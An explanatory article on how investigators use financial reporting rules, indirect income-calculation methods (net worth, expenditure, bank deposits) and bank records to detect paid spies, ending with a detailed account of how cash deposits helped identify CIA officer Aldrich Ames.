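Know-your-customer rules require financial firms to establish their customers' identities. In the United States, these rules have applied to cryptocurrency exchanges since at least 2013, when FinCEN said it regarded exchanges as money transmitters. An exchange typically holds a customer's identity document, address, linked bank account, login records and full trading history. Once investigators trace funds to an exchange, these records can link a blockchain address to a name.

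Customers of cryptocurrency exchanges have little legal protection against government requests for their records. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a Coinbase customer had no constitutional privacy interest in the exchange's records of his transactions, so agents did not need a warrant. The notice procedure in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally doesn't cover exchanges.

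An identity check is only evidence of who opened an account. Someone else may be using the account, so investigators compare the identity documents with login records, devices and withdrawals.

### The travel rule and stablecoins

The travel rule requires a financial firm that sends money to another firm to pass on details of the sender and recipient. An investigator who finds a payment at one exchange can use those details to identify the other party without starting again at the second exchange.

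The US rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, and FinCEN has long maintained that it covers cryptocurrency. In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for cross-border transfers and explicitly covering digital assets. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that FinCEN withdrew the plan on 9 November 2026 after receiving nearly 3,000 comments.

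The European Union is stricter. Since 30 December 2024, its rule has applied to cryptocurrency transfers of any size between regulated firms. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a private wallet they claim to own, the firm must check the claim. From 10 July 2027, another regulation will ban anonymous accounts at exchanges.

Investigators can also turn to stablecoin issuers, many of which can freeze coins in a particular wallet. EU rules for issuers took effect on 30 June 2024. The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, treats approved issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and requires them to be technically able to obey lawful orders to freeze coins. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. The Treasury was still taking comments in October 2026 on a proposed rule about issuing and selling stablecoins, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and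 FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*.

Many countries now have a travel rule on paper. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets money laundering standards, published its latest survey in July. FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions, or 83%, had passed travel rule legislation, up from 73% a year earlier. The percentage rose partly because fewer jurisdictions answered the question. The number reporting a law rose only from 85 to 91, which is 44% of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network. FATF did not ask every jurisdiction the question, and 58 did not reply to the survey at all.

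Enforcement is much rarer. Of those 91 jurisdictions, 55 had not yet issued any findings or taken any supervisory action over the rule. That is 60%, not the "almost half" given in the survey's summary. Only 36 had acted, about a third of all the jurisdictions that answered the survey. These figures are self-reported. In its own assessments of how well countries regulate cryptocurrency firms, FATF rated only 52 of 149 jurisdictions compliant or largely compliant.

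### Where coverage is thin

Reporting works only when a regulated firm handles the money and takes its duties seriously. People who send cryptocurrency directly between private wallets use no such firm, although the transfer usually appears on the public ledger. Some offshore exchanges check identities poorly or ignore requests. Decentralised finance services run largely on software, so they may have no obvious operator to regulate. Of the 142 jurisdictions that responded to FATF, 132 had not identified any decentralised finance services in their territory that FATF's standards would cover.

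Freezing powers also have limits. A stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group, which then launched its own coin and advertised it as immune to freezing.

Ordinary finance has gaps as well. The United States has delayed suspicious activity reporting by investment advisers until January 2028, according to FinCEN. It has also stopped requiring American companies to tell FinCEN who owns them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* notes that only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to file. If a handler pays a spy through an American company, FinCEN's records may therefore no longer show who owns it. Small payments are hard to detect under almost any rule, as the failure to stop cheap terrorist attacks suggests.

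### How useful are the reports?

Financial firms and other filers sent FinCEN about 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025. Most of the currency transaction reports will probably never be read. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, agencies looked at less than 3% of the reports from those ten years through the portal and their internal systems combined.

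The reports may be useful even if the share accessed is low, because nobody knows in advance which customer will become a suspect. A report may sit unread for years and then become important once someone has a name to search for. Access has also become much easier. In the year to April 1991, when Ames was still spying, federal law enforcement agencies accessed a little over 15,000 reports, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1991). The 5.4% in the recent audit amounts to roughly 9 million reports over a decade.

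The best evidence on how investigators use the reports comes from the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. In fiscal year 2025, the branch searched the report data in 94% of its cases, and the main subject had a currency transaction report in 66.8% of the investigations it opened (IRS, 2026). But only 11.7% of investigations began with a report of any kind. According to FinCEN, suspicious activity reports prompted 89.3% of those and currency transaction reports 9.2%. Currency transaction reports therefore started only about 1% of all the branch's investigations, which suggests they are much more useful for checking a known suspect than for finding an unknown one.

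Tax crime leaves more financial records than espionage, so the figures for spies are probably lower. The five FBI programmes for which FinCEN publishes figures do not include counterintelligence. Reports were linked to 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime but only 15.1% of those into international terrorism. Terrorism may be the closer comparison because, like espionage, it can involve small sums and motives other than profit. GAO's audit also leaves out intelligence agencies, which can search the same data.

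GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports, for instance by adjusting the threshold, without making reporting less useful to law enforcement. That may be true for crime in general but is doubtful for espionage. Most paid American spies on record received less than $100,000 in total, so few would have had a reason to deposit $73,000 in a day.

### Privacy and cost

Critics object that the government collects information about millions of people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. The House Judiciary Committee staff report *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) points out that financial data can reveal a person's religion, politics and movements, and says that federal agencies often get it without legal process.

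Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that if most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime, investigators should get a warrant instead of relying on the reports. A former FinCEN director told Anthony's panel that FBI staff had valued the data as a source of verified names and addresses. Anthony's figure of 275 is too low, however. It estimates how many IRS investigations began with suspicious activity reports, and the same method gives about 308 when all types of report are counted. It also leaves out investigations the FBI began.

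Compliance is expensive too. Lawmakers who want higher thresholds cite an estimate of $59 billion a year across the financial sector, according to Orrick (2026). The estimate comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, and it covers more than the cost of filing reports. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* gives more modest GAO figures for 2018, when compliance cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks GAO examined and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

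Law enforcement officials reply that they need reports on fairly small transactions. Guy Ficco, who heads criminal investigations at the IRS, calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right". The agency's 11.7% figure suggests that this happens in a minority of cases. Its figures on transaction size are more persuasive. The median amounts in the currency transaction reports its investigators used were between $12,000 and $12,543, so a $30,000 threshold would have eliminated more than half of those reports.

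The demand for warrants is harder to answer. An investigator with only a weak suspicion cannot get a warrant, and may not know which bank to name in it. A Section 314(a) request could identify the bank without a mass database, but it covers only accounts from the past year and transactions from the past six months, and espionage inquiries often look back much further. Banks generally have to keep records for only five years, so an old currency transaction report may be the only remaining record of a payment.

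## Calculating income that a person cannot explain

Financial records seldom show hidden income directly, so an investigator has to calculate it. If a couple's spending, saving and debt repayments in a year exceed their lawful income and new borrowing, some of the money came from elsewhere. American prosecutors used this reasoning against members of the Capone gang around 1931, and tax investigators still rely on it. The IRS's *Methods of Proof* (2024), a chapter of the manual for its criminal investigators, gives the formulas.

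The best known is the net worth method. Net worth is what a person owns less what they owe.

Unexplained income = closing net worth − opening net worth + living expenses − known income

After calculating the unexplained sum, a tax investigator applies deductions and exemptions to work out how much income was taxable. A counterintelligence investigator can usually skip this step.

### An invented household

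Suppose the analyst from the earlier examples is married, and a handler pays her $20,000 in cash one year and $40,000 the next. The investigator doesn't know about these payments. The couple's salaries total $90,000 a year after tax, all of which goes into a checking account. They spend $70,000 a year from that account on ordinary living costs and never withdraw cash.

In the first year they buy a house for $300,000. They pay $40,000 from savings and borrow the other $260,000, which the mortgage lender pays directly to the seller. Their mortgage payments are $18,000 a year, with $5,000 going toward the debt and $13,000 toward interest. The analyst deposits $8,000 of the handler's cash and spends $12,000 on a holiday, and the travel agent keeps a receipt.

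In the second year the couple take out a $15,000 bank loan, put it in the checking account, and buy a second car for $30,000. They also move $12,000 from checking to savings. The analyst deposits $25,000 in cash and spends $15,000 on travel, again with receipts.

| | Start of year 1 | End of year 1 | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at home | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Checking account | $5,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
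| Savings account | $50,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| House, at cost | – | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cars, at cost | $15,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Mortgage owed | – | −$255,000 | −$250,000 |
| Bank loan owed | – | – | −$15,000 |
| **Net worth** | **$71,000** | **$86,000** | **$118,000** |

In the first year, net worth rises by $15,000. Living expenses are $95,000, made up of $70,000 of ordinary spending, $13,000 of interest and the $12,000 holiday. The increase in net worth and the living expenses add up to $110,000, which is $20,000 more than the couple's salaries. In the second year, net worth rises by $32,000 and living expenses are $98,000, so the unexplained sum is $40,000. These sums match the two payments, which the investigator has not seen.

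The house stays in the table at its purchase price. If the investigator raised that figure to $330,000 because local prices had gone up, the couple would appear to have received another $30,000. The IRS therefore tells agents to ignore changes in market value.

### Measuring spending or deposits instead

The expenditure method starts from everything the couple did with money during the year, then subtracts the sources the investigator can account for.

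| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| House or car bought | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Added to bank balances | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Mortgage debt repaid | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Living expenses | $95,000 | $98,000 |
| Less new borrowing | −$260,000 | −$15,000 |
| Less savings used | −$40,000 | – |
| Less salaries | −$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **$20,000** | **$40,000** |

The bank deposits method starts with the money deposited in a person's accounts. The investigator adds documented cash spending, because that money never reached a bank, and subtracts deposits that were not income.

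| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits to checking | $98,000 | $130,000 |
| Deposits to savings | – | $12,000 |
| Cash spending | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| Less bank loan | – | −$15,000 |
| Less transfer between accounts | – | −$12,000 |
| Less salaries | −$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **$20,000** | **$40,000** |

The mortgage is not in this table because it never passed through the couple's accounts. The bank loan did, so the investigator has to subtract it from their deposits.

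Getting the same answer three times is a useful check on the arithmetic, but all three results can share an error. If the couple had $20,000 hidden at home before the first year and spent or deposited it later, each result would be too high by that amount.

The choice of method depends mainly on where the money went. The net worth method suits people who buy property or build up savings. It is much less useful against someone who spends everything and ends the year no richer, which is why the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* recommends the expenditure method for spending on things like restaurants and travel. The deposits method works best when most of a person's income goes through a bank. To use it in a tax prosecution, the government must also show that the person had some income-producing activity and made regular deposits that looked like income. The activity can be illegal,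 and courts have accepted bribery, embezzlement and attempted assassinations. The method still fits poorly when a salaried official has made only two unusual cash deposits.

The cash method, a simpler variant, may suit a spy paid in banknotes better. It subtracts known sources of cash from known uses. The analyst deposited $8,000 in cash and spent another $12,000 in the first year, with no withdrawals to account for either, so the method gives $20,000 in unexplained income. The IRS considers the method most appropriate for bribery, drug dealing and similar crimes, but courts know it less well, so the agency tells agents to use it only when the other methods are unavailable.

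### Counting the same money twice

If the investigator forgets to remove the $12,000 transfer in the second year, the deposits method gives $52,000 of unexplained income instead of $40,000, because the money was already counted when it entered the checking account. An innocent couple who made the same transfer would appear to have $12,000 of hidden income, and if they moved the money between accounts five times, they would appear to have $60,000. The net worth method avoids this mistake because a transfer lowers one balance and raises the other by the same amount.

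Cash causes the same problem and is harder to sort out. In an example from the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2001), a taxpayer earns $25,000 and deposits all of it, then withdraws $7,000 in cash and redeposits it, bringing total deposits to $32,000. Investigators must subtract the $7,000 unless they can show that the withdrawn cash went elsewhere, for instance because every cash deposit came before the first withdrawal. This rule protects innocent people but sometimes hides real income.

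Spending calculations can count the same money twice. In *United States v. Caserta* (1952), a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the government had counted both the defendant's cash withdrawals and his purchases. The judge imagined a man who withdraws $500 and spends $200 of it on an overcoat and a suit. Counting both the withdrawal and the purchases would put his spending at $700.

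### Holland and its safeguards

The leading case on these calculations is the Supreme Court's *Holland v. United States* (1954). Marion Holland and his wife bought a hotel early in 1946. Over three years they reported about $31,000 in taxable income while their net worth apparently grew by about $113,000. A jury convicted the couple of evading tax for 1948 but acquitted the husband of the charges for 1946 and 1947.

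The Supreme Court upheld the convictions but called the method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that courts must examine its use closely. The justices worried that jurors would treat the totals as proof of a crime, and that an honest person might not be able to reconstruct years of finances. They required the government to meet three conditions.

Investigators must establish a suspect's opening net worth with reasonable certainty. Any asset they miss at the start may look like new income when the owner sells or spends it. This can take a great deal of work. In one case that the IRS uses as an example, agents canvassed 47 banks, 71 brokerage firms and 13 lenders. In another, described in the *Criminal Tax Manual*, about 20 agents worked for three and a half years and nearly 300 potential witnesses were interviewed. An agency could do this for a few suspects, but not for everyone who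 holds a clearance.

The government must also pursue reasonable leads to innocent sources of income. If a defendant offers a checkable explanation that would clear them and agents don't check it, the judge may treat it as true and stop the case. Pursuing these leads is difficult in a secret inquiry because the suspect is the person best able to mention, say, an inheritance, and investigators may not want to question the suspect for months. An early calculation can therefore only be provisional.

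Finally, the government must have evidence that the money was taxable income. In *Holland*, the hotel was a likely source, because the couple reported only about a quarter of the profit that the previous owner had declared. In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the Supreme Court added that the government need not prove a likely source if it rules out every nontaxable one. Payments for spying are taxable too, so prosecutors could bring tax charges against Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman in John Walker's spy ring. But a likely taxable source is enough only for the tax case. If the analyst's husband had an undeclared business, that would also be a likely taxable source, so investigators would still need other evidence that a handler had paid her.

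### Testing a hoard of cash or a family gift

Defendants often say that the money was old savings kept in cash. This defence is attractive because a hoard can be any size and needs no records, and the government has to show that the cash did not exist several years earlier.

The Hollands said they had started 1946 with $113,000 in currency, almost exactly the increase in wealth they needed to explain. They claimed to have had $104,000 of it since before 1933, and to have kept the money, mostly in $100 bills, in a bag, a suitcase and a box at different times. The government had no direct evidence against this, but it showed how the couple had lived while they supposedly had the money. They had lost their café, left $35,000 of debts unpaid, and lost their furniture over a balance of $92.20. Later they bought things in instalments and with small bills. Agents also went through Holland's tax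 returns back to 1913 and found too little income for him to have saved that much. The Supreme Court thought the jury was fully justified in rejecting the story.

The IRS advises agents to establish early whether the subject had a cash hoard by asking what was the most cash they ever had, where they kept it, who knew about it and what denominations it was in. The agent can then work out whether the money would have fitted in the safe or box, and ask to see whatever remains. Old loan applications are useful because people list their assets when they want credit. Bounced cheques and minimum card payments are also evidence against a hoard.

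When the subject won't talk, agents can calculate an upper limit on the cash the person had. In the IRS's example, a person had $105,000 available over six years and spent $50,000 on living costs, leaving at most $55,000. Agents could trace $52,000 of that into assets and debt repayments, so the person could have had no more than $3,000 in cash at the end. This works only if the agents have found all the money that came in.

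The analyst might claim that her $60,000 was old savings. An investigator would ask why the couple borrowed $15,000 at interest in the second year if they still had tens of thousands of dollars at home. The loan suggests that they had no such savings but does not prove it, since some people distrust banks or hide money from a spouse. A changed story is stronger evidence. In *United States v. Gay* (1978), the defendant told agents that he and his wife had no more than $13,000, then testified to a hoard of more than $100,000. The Justice Department cites the case as one where the jury was entitled to disbelieve him.

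A gift from relatives is easier to test because someone else must have had the money first. In *United States v. Sclafani*, a taxpayer claimed that his father-in-law had secretly given him $125,000 in cash in 1938, but he did not mention it until a tax agent questioned him more than a decade later. Agents should interview the supposed donor, look for gift tax returns and find out whether the donor could have afforded the gift. They can check a claimed inheritance against probate records. If the subject gives one specific explanation and it proves false, the government does not have to disprove others. A claimed gift from a wealthy relative abroad is much harder to check, particularly if the relative is willing to lie.

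### Where the calculation fails

Unknown foreign assets can cause errors in either direction. If the handler had paid the analyst's $60,000 into a foreign account that nobody found, and she had left it there, all three methods would have given zero. If she had honestly owned a foreign account for years and brought $60,000 home, the methods could have given $60,000 of income that she never received. Money that a recruit never collects, like the money in Adolf Tolkachev's escrow account, is also missing from every balance.

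A spouse's wealth is another common source of error. Suppose the husband had received a $30,000 inheritance in the second year and put it into a joint account that the investigator was already examining. If the investigator didn't know about the inheritance, the unexplained total for that year would rise from $40,000 to $70,000. Where a couple's money is too mixed to trace, the IRS has agents calculate income for both and deduct the spouse's share, but the agents still need to know what the spouse received.

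All three methods leave out cash spent without a record. If the travel agent had kept no receipt for the $12,000 holiday, each would give only $8,000 for the first year. The IRS concedes that even a thorough investigation will miss some cash spent on groceries, meals and petrol.

### Estimating a lifestyle when records are missing

An investigator can partly fill such gaps by estimating what a household must have spent. If card statements show a couple buying almost no food for a year, they presumably paid for it in cash. The investigator could then add a deliberately low figure, say $6,000, to their known spending. In criminal cases, though, the IRS tells agents to leave out estimated living costs unless the subject agrees to them or a minimum figure is proper.

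The caution makes sense because any error in the estimate causes an equal error in the result. Suppose the investigator had no record of the couple's $70,000 of ordinary spending and estimated it from similar households, with a possible error of 20%, or $14,000, either way. The true hidden income in the first year was $20,000, but the calculation could give anything from $6,000 to $34,000. For an innocent couple with the same spending, it could show as much as $14,000 of hidden income that did not exist. If the handler had paid only $5,000, the possible error would be nearly three times the payment. The 20% is invented, but the error in even a good estimate of a family's living costs can easily exceed a small bribe.

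The IRS gives no error rates for its methods. To measure them, researchers would need cases in which the true income later became known, perhaps from a confession or a handler's accounts. Appeals show some of what goes wrong, but not how often. In *Kirsch v. United States* (1949), a court reversed a conviction because an agent had counted all deposits as income despite knowing that some were not.

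Investigators can partly check whether deposits are income by sampling them. In *United States v. Slutsky* (1973), a case about the owners of a Catskills resort, agents could not identify about $8.6 million of the deposits they had counted as income. They examined nearly every item above $1,000 and a random sample of 1,447 smaller ones, and virtually all proved to be income, according to the Justice Department. Most of the smaller cheques had a room number on the back. A spy's few cash deposits do not give an investigator a comparable set of records to sample.

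## How bank deposits identified Aldrich Ames

An investigator can sometimes learn more from the date of a deposit than from its size. In 1992, CIA officers studied the bank records of their colleague Aldrich Ames, some of them seven years old, and compared the dates of his cash deposits with the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. They concluded that he was the spy they had been seeking for almost six years.

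Ames ran the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations at CIA headquarters, so he could read the files on the agency's sources inside the Soviet government. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) traces his spying to money trouble. His divorce left him owing about $46,000 in old debts and payments to his first wife. In April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for $50,000. Two months later he gave the KGB, the Soviet security service, documents identifying more than ten important sources. The KGB arrested so many people so quickly that by the end of the year CIA officers knew they had a serious problem. Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the sources Ames exposed.

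In October 1986, a four-person CIA team led by Jeanne Vertefeuille, a veteran of Soviet counterintelligence, began looking for the cause. A spy inside the CIA was one possible explanation, but the KGB might instead have been reading the agency's messages or have got into its Moscow offices. Senior managers chose people who knew Soviet operations and did not ask for anyone trained in financial investigation.

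### The officer with an inheritance

In 1988 a CIA employee reported that an officer in the Soviet division was spending far more than they earned. The tip looked promising because the officer had access to some of the betrayed cases and a history of difficulty with polygraph (lie detector) tests. An investigator confirmed the overspending, but the officer showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance.

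The inquiry lasted a year and took up much of the time of the only investigator working on the losses. The CIA moved the officer away from sensitive operations anyway. Asking about an inheritance at the start might have saved months but would also have warned a guilty officer.

The episode probably made the team slower to act on the next similar tip, which was about Ames. His wife also supposedly came from a rich family.

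### A house without a mortgage

The tip came in November 1989 from Diana Worthen, a friend and colleague of Ames whom the CIA later named in its account of the search. She knew that he had been short of money before the agency posted him to Rome in 1986. He was now back and had an expensive house in Arlington, Virginia. She also knew about the lost sources and that Ames had been in a position to betray them. She knew his wife, Rosario, well enough to say that her family was not wealthy.

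This was a much better lead than the one in 1988, because Worthen had connected the new money with Ames's access to the secrets and had ruled out the obvious innocent explanation.

The job of checking it went to Dan Payne, the investigator who had spent a year on the inheritance. According to Time's *The Ames Spy Hunt*, he was the only investigator in Vertefeuille's unit. Payne found in public records that the house had cost $540,000 and had no mortgage. He also requested any currency reports in Ames's name, and in January 1990 the Treasury sent three: a $13,000 cash deposit in 1985, a $15,000 cash deposit in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107 after Ames returned from Rome. The three transactions totaled roughly a year's salary.

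The reports covered only a small part of the cash. Leslie Wiser, the FBI agent who later supervised the case, testified that the Ameses had deposited tens of thousands of dollars from 1985 on in amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspects Ordered to Transfer Overseas Money to U.S* (1994). But the three matches showed that Ames had unusual amounts of cash in 1985 and 1986, when the CIA lost its sources. The CIA Inspector General found that officers did not consider the transactions particularly significant at the time.

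### Two years of diversions

The inquiry then stalled. In the month the Treasury replied, Payne left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, the team sent him overseas to question a source about a different suspected leak, and then to Europe to find out what was in newly opened East German intelligence files. In August 1990 a defector described a CIA officer whom the KGB had supposedly recruited in the 1970s. Investigators spent more than a year on that lead before deciding it was unreliable.

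Payne returned briefly to Ames in September 1990 and ordered a credit check. It showed nothing unusual, which is unsurprising because Ames had bought his house outright. It also listed local banks where Ames had accounts, but the CIA didn't ask those banks for his records until 1992.

In December Payne wrote to the CIA's Office of Security about the house, the three cash transactions and a Jaguar worth about $49,000. He asked for a new background investigation and a polygraph test. He also listed possible innocent explanations, including life insurance on Ames's mother, money from Rosario's family and loans from a credit union. Security staff checked the credit union and found that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards the Jaguar, which made the purchase look less suspicious. But he had taken out the loan while he had hundreds of thousands of dollars from the KGB. The staff did not approach any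 other financial institution, and officials later said they had not known they had the legal authority to do so.

The background investigation, completed in April 1991, was thorough. Colleagues said Ames lived well beyond a government salary, and one understood he had paid cash for a house costing more than $500,000. The security officer who assessed the results saw no counterintelligence implications.

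The polygraph examiners did not see those results, because Ames took his first test on the day the investigation was completed. He volunteered that his money came mainly from his mother-in-law. The test indicated deception on a question about foreign contacts, but four days later he passed a second test with a different examiner. In file notes, the first examiner admitted being "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

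### The rich family in Colombia

The innocent explanation for Ames's wealth now depended on money from his wife Rosario's relatives in Colombia. Before the couple married, friends had told a CIA investigator that she came from a prominent, wealthy family, but the agency had made no financial checks in Colombia. Ames encouraged his colleagues to believe that the money came from her family.

In July 1991 the CIA sent an officer to Bogotá to find out more. Relying on very limited information, the officer reported that the family was well known, politically connected and financially stable, and had once donated land worth several million dollars. The team put the Ames inquiry on hold that autumn, reassured by this report and the second polygraph test.

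But the report did not address whether the family had given Ames any money. Ames expected questions about the house and had a notarised letter prepared that presented it as a gift from his mother-in-law, but he later said nobody ever asked.

According to the CIA's account, the team continued its other inquiries after Worthen's tip because people believed Rosario's family was rich. Worthen was the only person known to have told them otherwise.

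### Matching deposits to lunches

In 1991 the CIA and the FBI formed a joint team, with two people from each agency. The team identified 198 CIA employees who had access to the betrayed cases and chose 29 for priority attention. Those involved then voted by each ranking the six people they felt most uneasy about, and Ames came first.

Sandy Grimes, a CIA specialist in Soviet operations, compiled a chronology of Ames's life. In an interview with the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, she described it as a daily log that included card purchases, lunches and cigarette breaks. The team did not make one for any other suspect.

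In spring 1992 Payne was told to finish the financial inquiry he had begun in 1989. The CIA requested records from Ames's banks and card companies under the Right to Financial Privacy Act, and replies began to arrive in June. Ames and his wife were charging up to $30,000 a month to their cards. By August the team knew that hundreds of thousands of dollars had passed through Ames's bank accounts.

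Ames had permission to meet Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat, supposedly to judge whether the CIA could recruit him. Chuvakhin was actually carrying documents and cash between Ames and the KGB. Ames reported some of their lunches to make the meetings look legitimate, so the CIA had the dates of those lunches in its files.

As Payne read out newly arrived bank records, Grimes typed them into the chronology. Grimes noticed that Ames had reported lunch with Chuvakhin on 17 May 1985 and deposited $9,000 the next day. Two more matches followed. Grimes told the interviewer she could not remember their exact dates, but a Washington Times (2013) review of *Circle of Treason*, her book with Vertefeuille, gives them.

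| Lunch with Chuvakhin | Deposit | Amount | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 1985 | 18 May 1985 | $9,000 | One day |
| 2 July 1985 | 5 July 1985 | $5,000 | Three days |
| 31 July 1985 | 31 July 1985 | $8,500 | Same day |

Grimes immediately told her superior, Paul Redmond, that Ames was a Russian spy. The inspectors general of the CIA and the Justice Department date the discovery to August 1992, although Time puts it in October.

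Ames made all three deposits before he married Rosario on 10 August 1985, so her family was a less likely source of the money. He later admitted that Chuvakhin had given him $50,000 in cash at the lunch on 17 May.

### Could the matches have been a coincidence?

The FBI eventually identified at least 14 meetings between Ames and Chuvakhin from May 1985 to July 1986, a period of about 430 days. Suppose, for illustration, that Ames made 20 deposits in that time, on dates unrelated to the meetings.

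Each deposit would then have a 14 in 430 chance of falling on the day after a meeting. On average, 20 deposits would produce 20 × 14 ÷ 430, or about 0.65, next-day matches. Three or more matches would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

This calculation overstates the strength of the first three matches, because only the May deposit came the day after a lunch. To include the other two, an investigator would have to count any deposit made on the day of a lunch or in the next three days. The expected number of chance matches then rises to about 2.6, and three or more would occur about half the time, so the dates alone were weak evidence.

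The amounts made coincidence less plausible, because the three deposits totaled $22,500 in less than eleven weeks, about seven months of Ames's average take-home pay.

The team also found more matches. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) describes a strong correlation between the meetings and large cash deposits, which Ames usually made on the next business day. The report gives no count, but in the illustration even six next-day matches would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

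Grimes had recorded so many kinds of activity that some were bound to coincide with deposits. This is less of a problem here because meetings with a Soviet diplomat were an obvious thing to check. A more serious weakness is that the team examined the finances of only one of the 29 priority suspects, Ames, so it had nobody to compare him with. It apparently chose him because he was the only one already known to have unexplained wealth. Some of the other 28 may also have had strange deposits, whether from an inheritance or an illicit source. Grimes herself worried about this, saying that if she was wrong about Ames, the real spy would get away.

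### How much money the investigators found

The figures for Ames's finances come from different stages of the inquiry and measure different things.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Take-home pay, April 1985 to November 1993 | $336,164 |
| Known spending in the same period | At least $1,397,300 |
| Spending beyond take-home pay | At least $1,061,136 |
| Income from no known source | $1,326,310 |
| KGB payments by May 1989 | More than $1.8 million |

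Subtracting Ames's pay from his spending is a rough version of the expenditure method. He spent more than four times what he took home. His card payments alone came to $455,000, more than his take-home pay for the period.

The $1,326,310 figure comes from the full financial analysis, which the CIA completed in mid-1993. According to The Washington Times, the figure covers 1985 to 1991. It is higher than the spending gap despite covering a shorter period, probably because it includes money that Ames had received but not spent.

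Ames's case is a rare one in which such a calculation can be compared with what a handler actually paid. The KGB gave him a statement of his account in 1989, and the FBI later recovered it. It showed payments of about $1.8 million by that spring, so the investigators' total was at least $470,000 too low. They had found little more than half of the $2.5 million that Ames is believed to have received by the time of his arrest.

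Much of the missing money had probably never reached an American bank. Ames deposited at least $950,000 in Swiss accounts while he was in Rome. A prosecutor told the court that, after Ames's arrest, Swiss officials refused to freeze the accounts or provide information about them because they regarded espionage as a political crime. The KGB was also holding money for him in Moscow, which totaled $1.9 million by November 1993.

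### What the money left unproved

Until the team matched the deposits to Ames's lunches with Chuvakhin, his wealth had several possible explanations. Grimes said Ames might have been running drugs or bringing emeralds from Colombia. The match made payment by Chuvakhin much more likely, but it did not show what Ames had given in return. The CIA had authorised the lunches, and no bank record named Chuvakhin as the source of the cash.

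The wire transfers showed even less about who was paying Ames. They totaled about $1 million, and in October 1992 the team learned that most had come from Ames's own account at Credit Suisse in Zurich. He had received the money elsewhere, and American records did not identify who had paid him.

The FBI opened its case on 12 May 1993, according to Time. Agents monitored Ames's home and office electronically, with orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They also put a tracking device in his car. In June they searched his office and found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his job.

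On 15 September agents searching Ames's household rubbish found a torn note about a secret meeting in Bogotá. According to the CIA Inspector General, officials became certain he was a spy only after this discovery. In October agents searched his house and copied computer files about his dealings with the KGB, including past payments. They overheard him telling his wife that he would leave a signal, and then found a chalk mark on a mailbox listed in his files as a signal site.

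Ames flew to Bogotá on 1 November and met his handler, who gave him a large amount of cash. Between 3 and 10 November the FBI detected deposits of about $43,200. Grimes had found the same pattern in the records for 1985, but now the agents could also listen to Ames discussing the trip with his wife.

The FBI had hoped to catch Ames exchanging documents for money but never did. He was due to attend a conference in Moscow, and the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994 rather than let him go. He pleaded guilty in April and received a life sentence, so no jury decided what the deposits proved.

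### Did money catch him?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that sudden affluence made Ames the focus of the inquiry. The CIA Inspector General called the match between his deposits and meetings an "essential element" in turning the search towards him. His access to the lost cases mattered too, but he stood out mainly for his money, since about 40 CIA employees had comparably broad access.

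The CIA had matched Ames's deposits to the meetings in summer 1992, and FBI staff later agreed that this alone had been enough to open an investigation. Some officials instead credited a Russian informant. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* reports that in spring 1993 a former Communist intelligence officer gave the FBI a description that fitted Ames so closely that he became the focus within days. One official said that without it the FBI would have continued "at a very, very slow pace". The description may well explain why the FBI moved when it did, but the informant probably made up for the FBI's delay in acting on the financial evidence and was not needed to identify Ames.

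The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the records behind the match existed by 1987 or 1988, but neither agency asked for them until the summer of 1992. The match came almost three years after Worthen's tip, but within about three months of the final round of requests to banks. The CIA Inspector General estimated that understaffing the financial inquiry delayed Ames's identification by at least two years. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994) found that neglected leads should have exposed him perhaps several years before his arrest.

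Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight. In 1989 the CIA did not know it had a spy, and Payne had just spent a year investigating a big spender who turned out to be innocent. But by January 1990 he had evidence that Ames had bought a house for cash and made large cash transactions in the years of the losses, as well as a witness who said the family money did not exist. That was enough to justify asking for bank statements, and the CIA had no good reason to wait until 1992.

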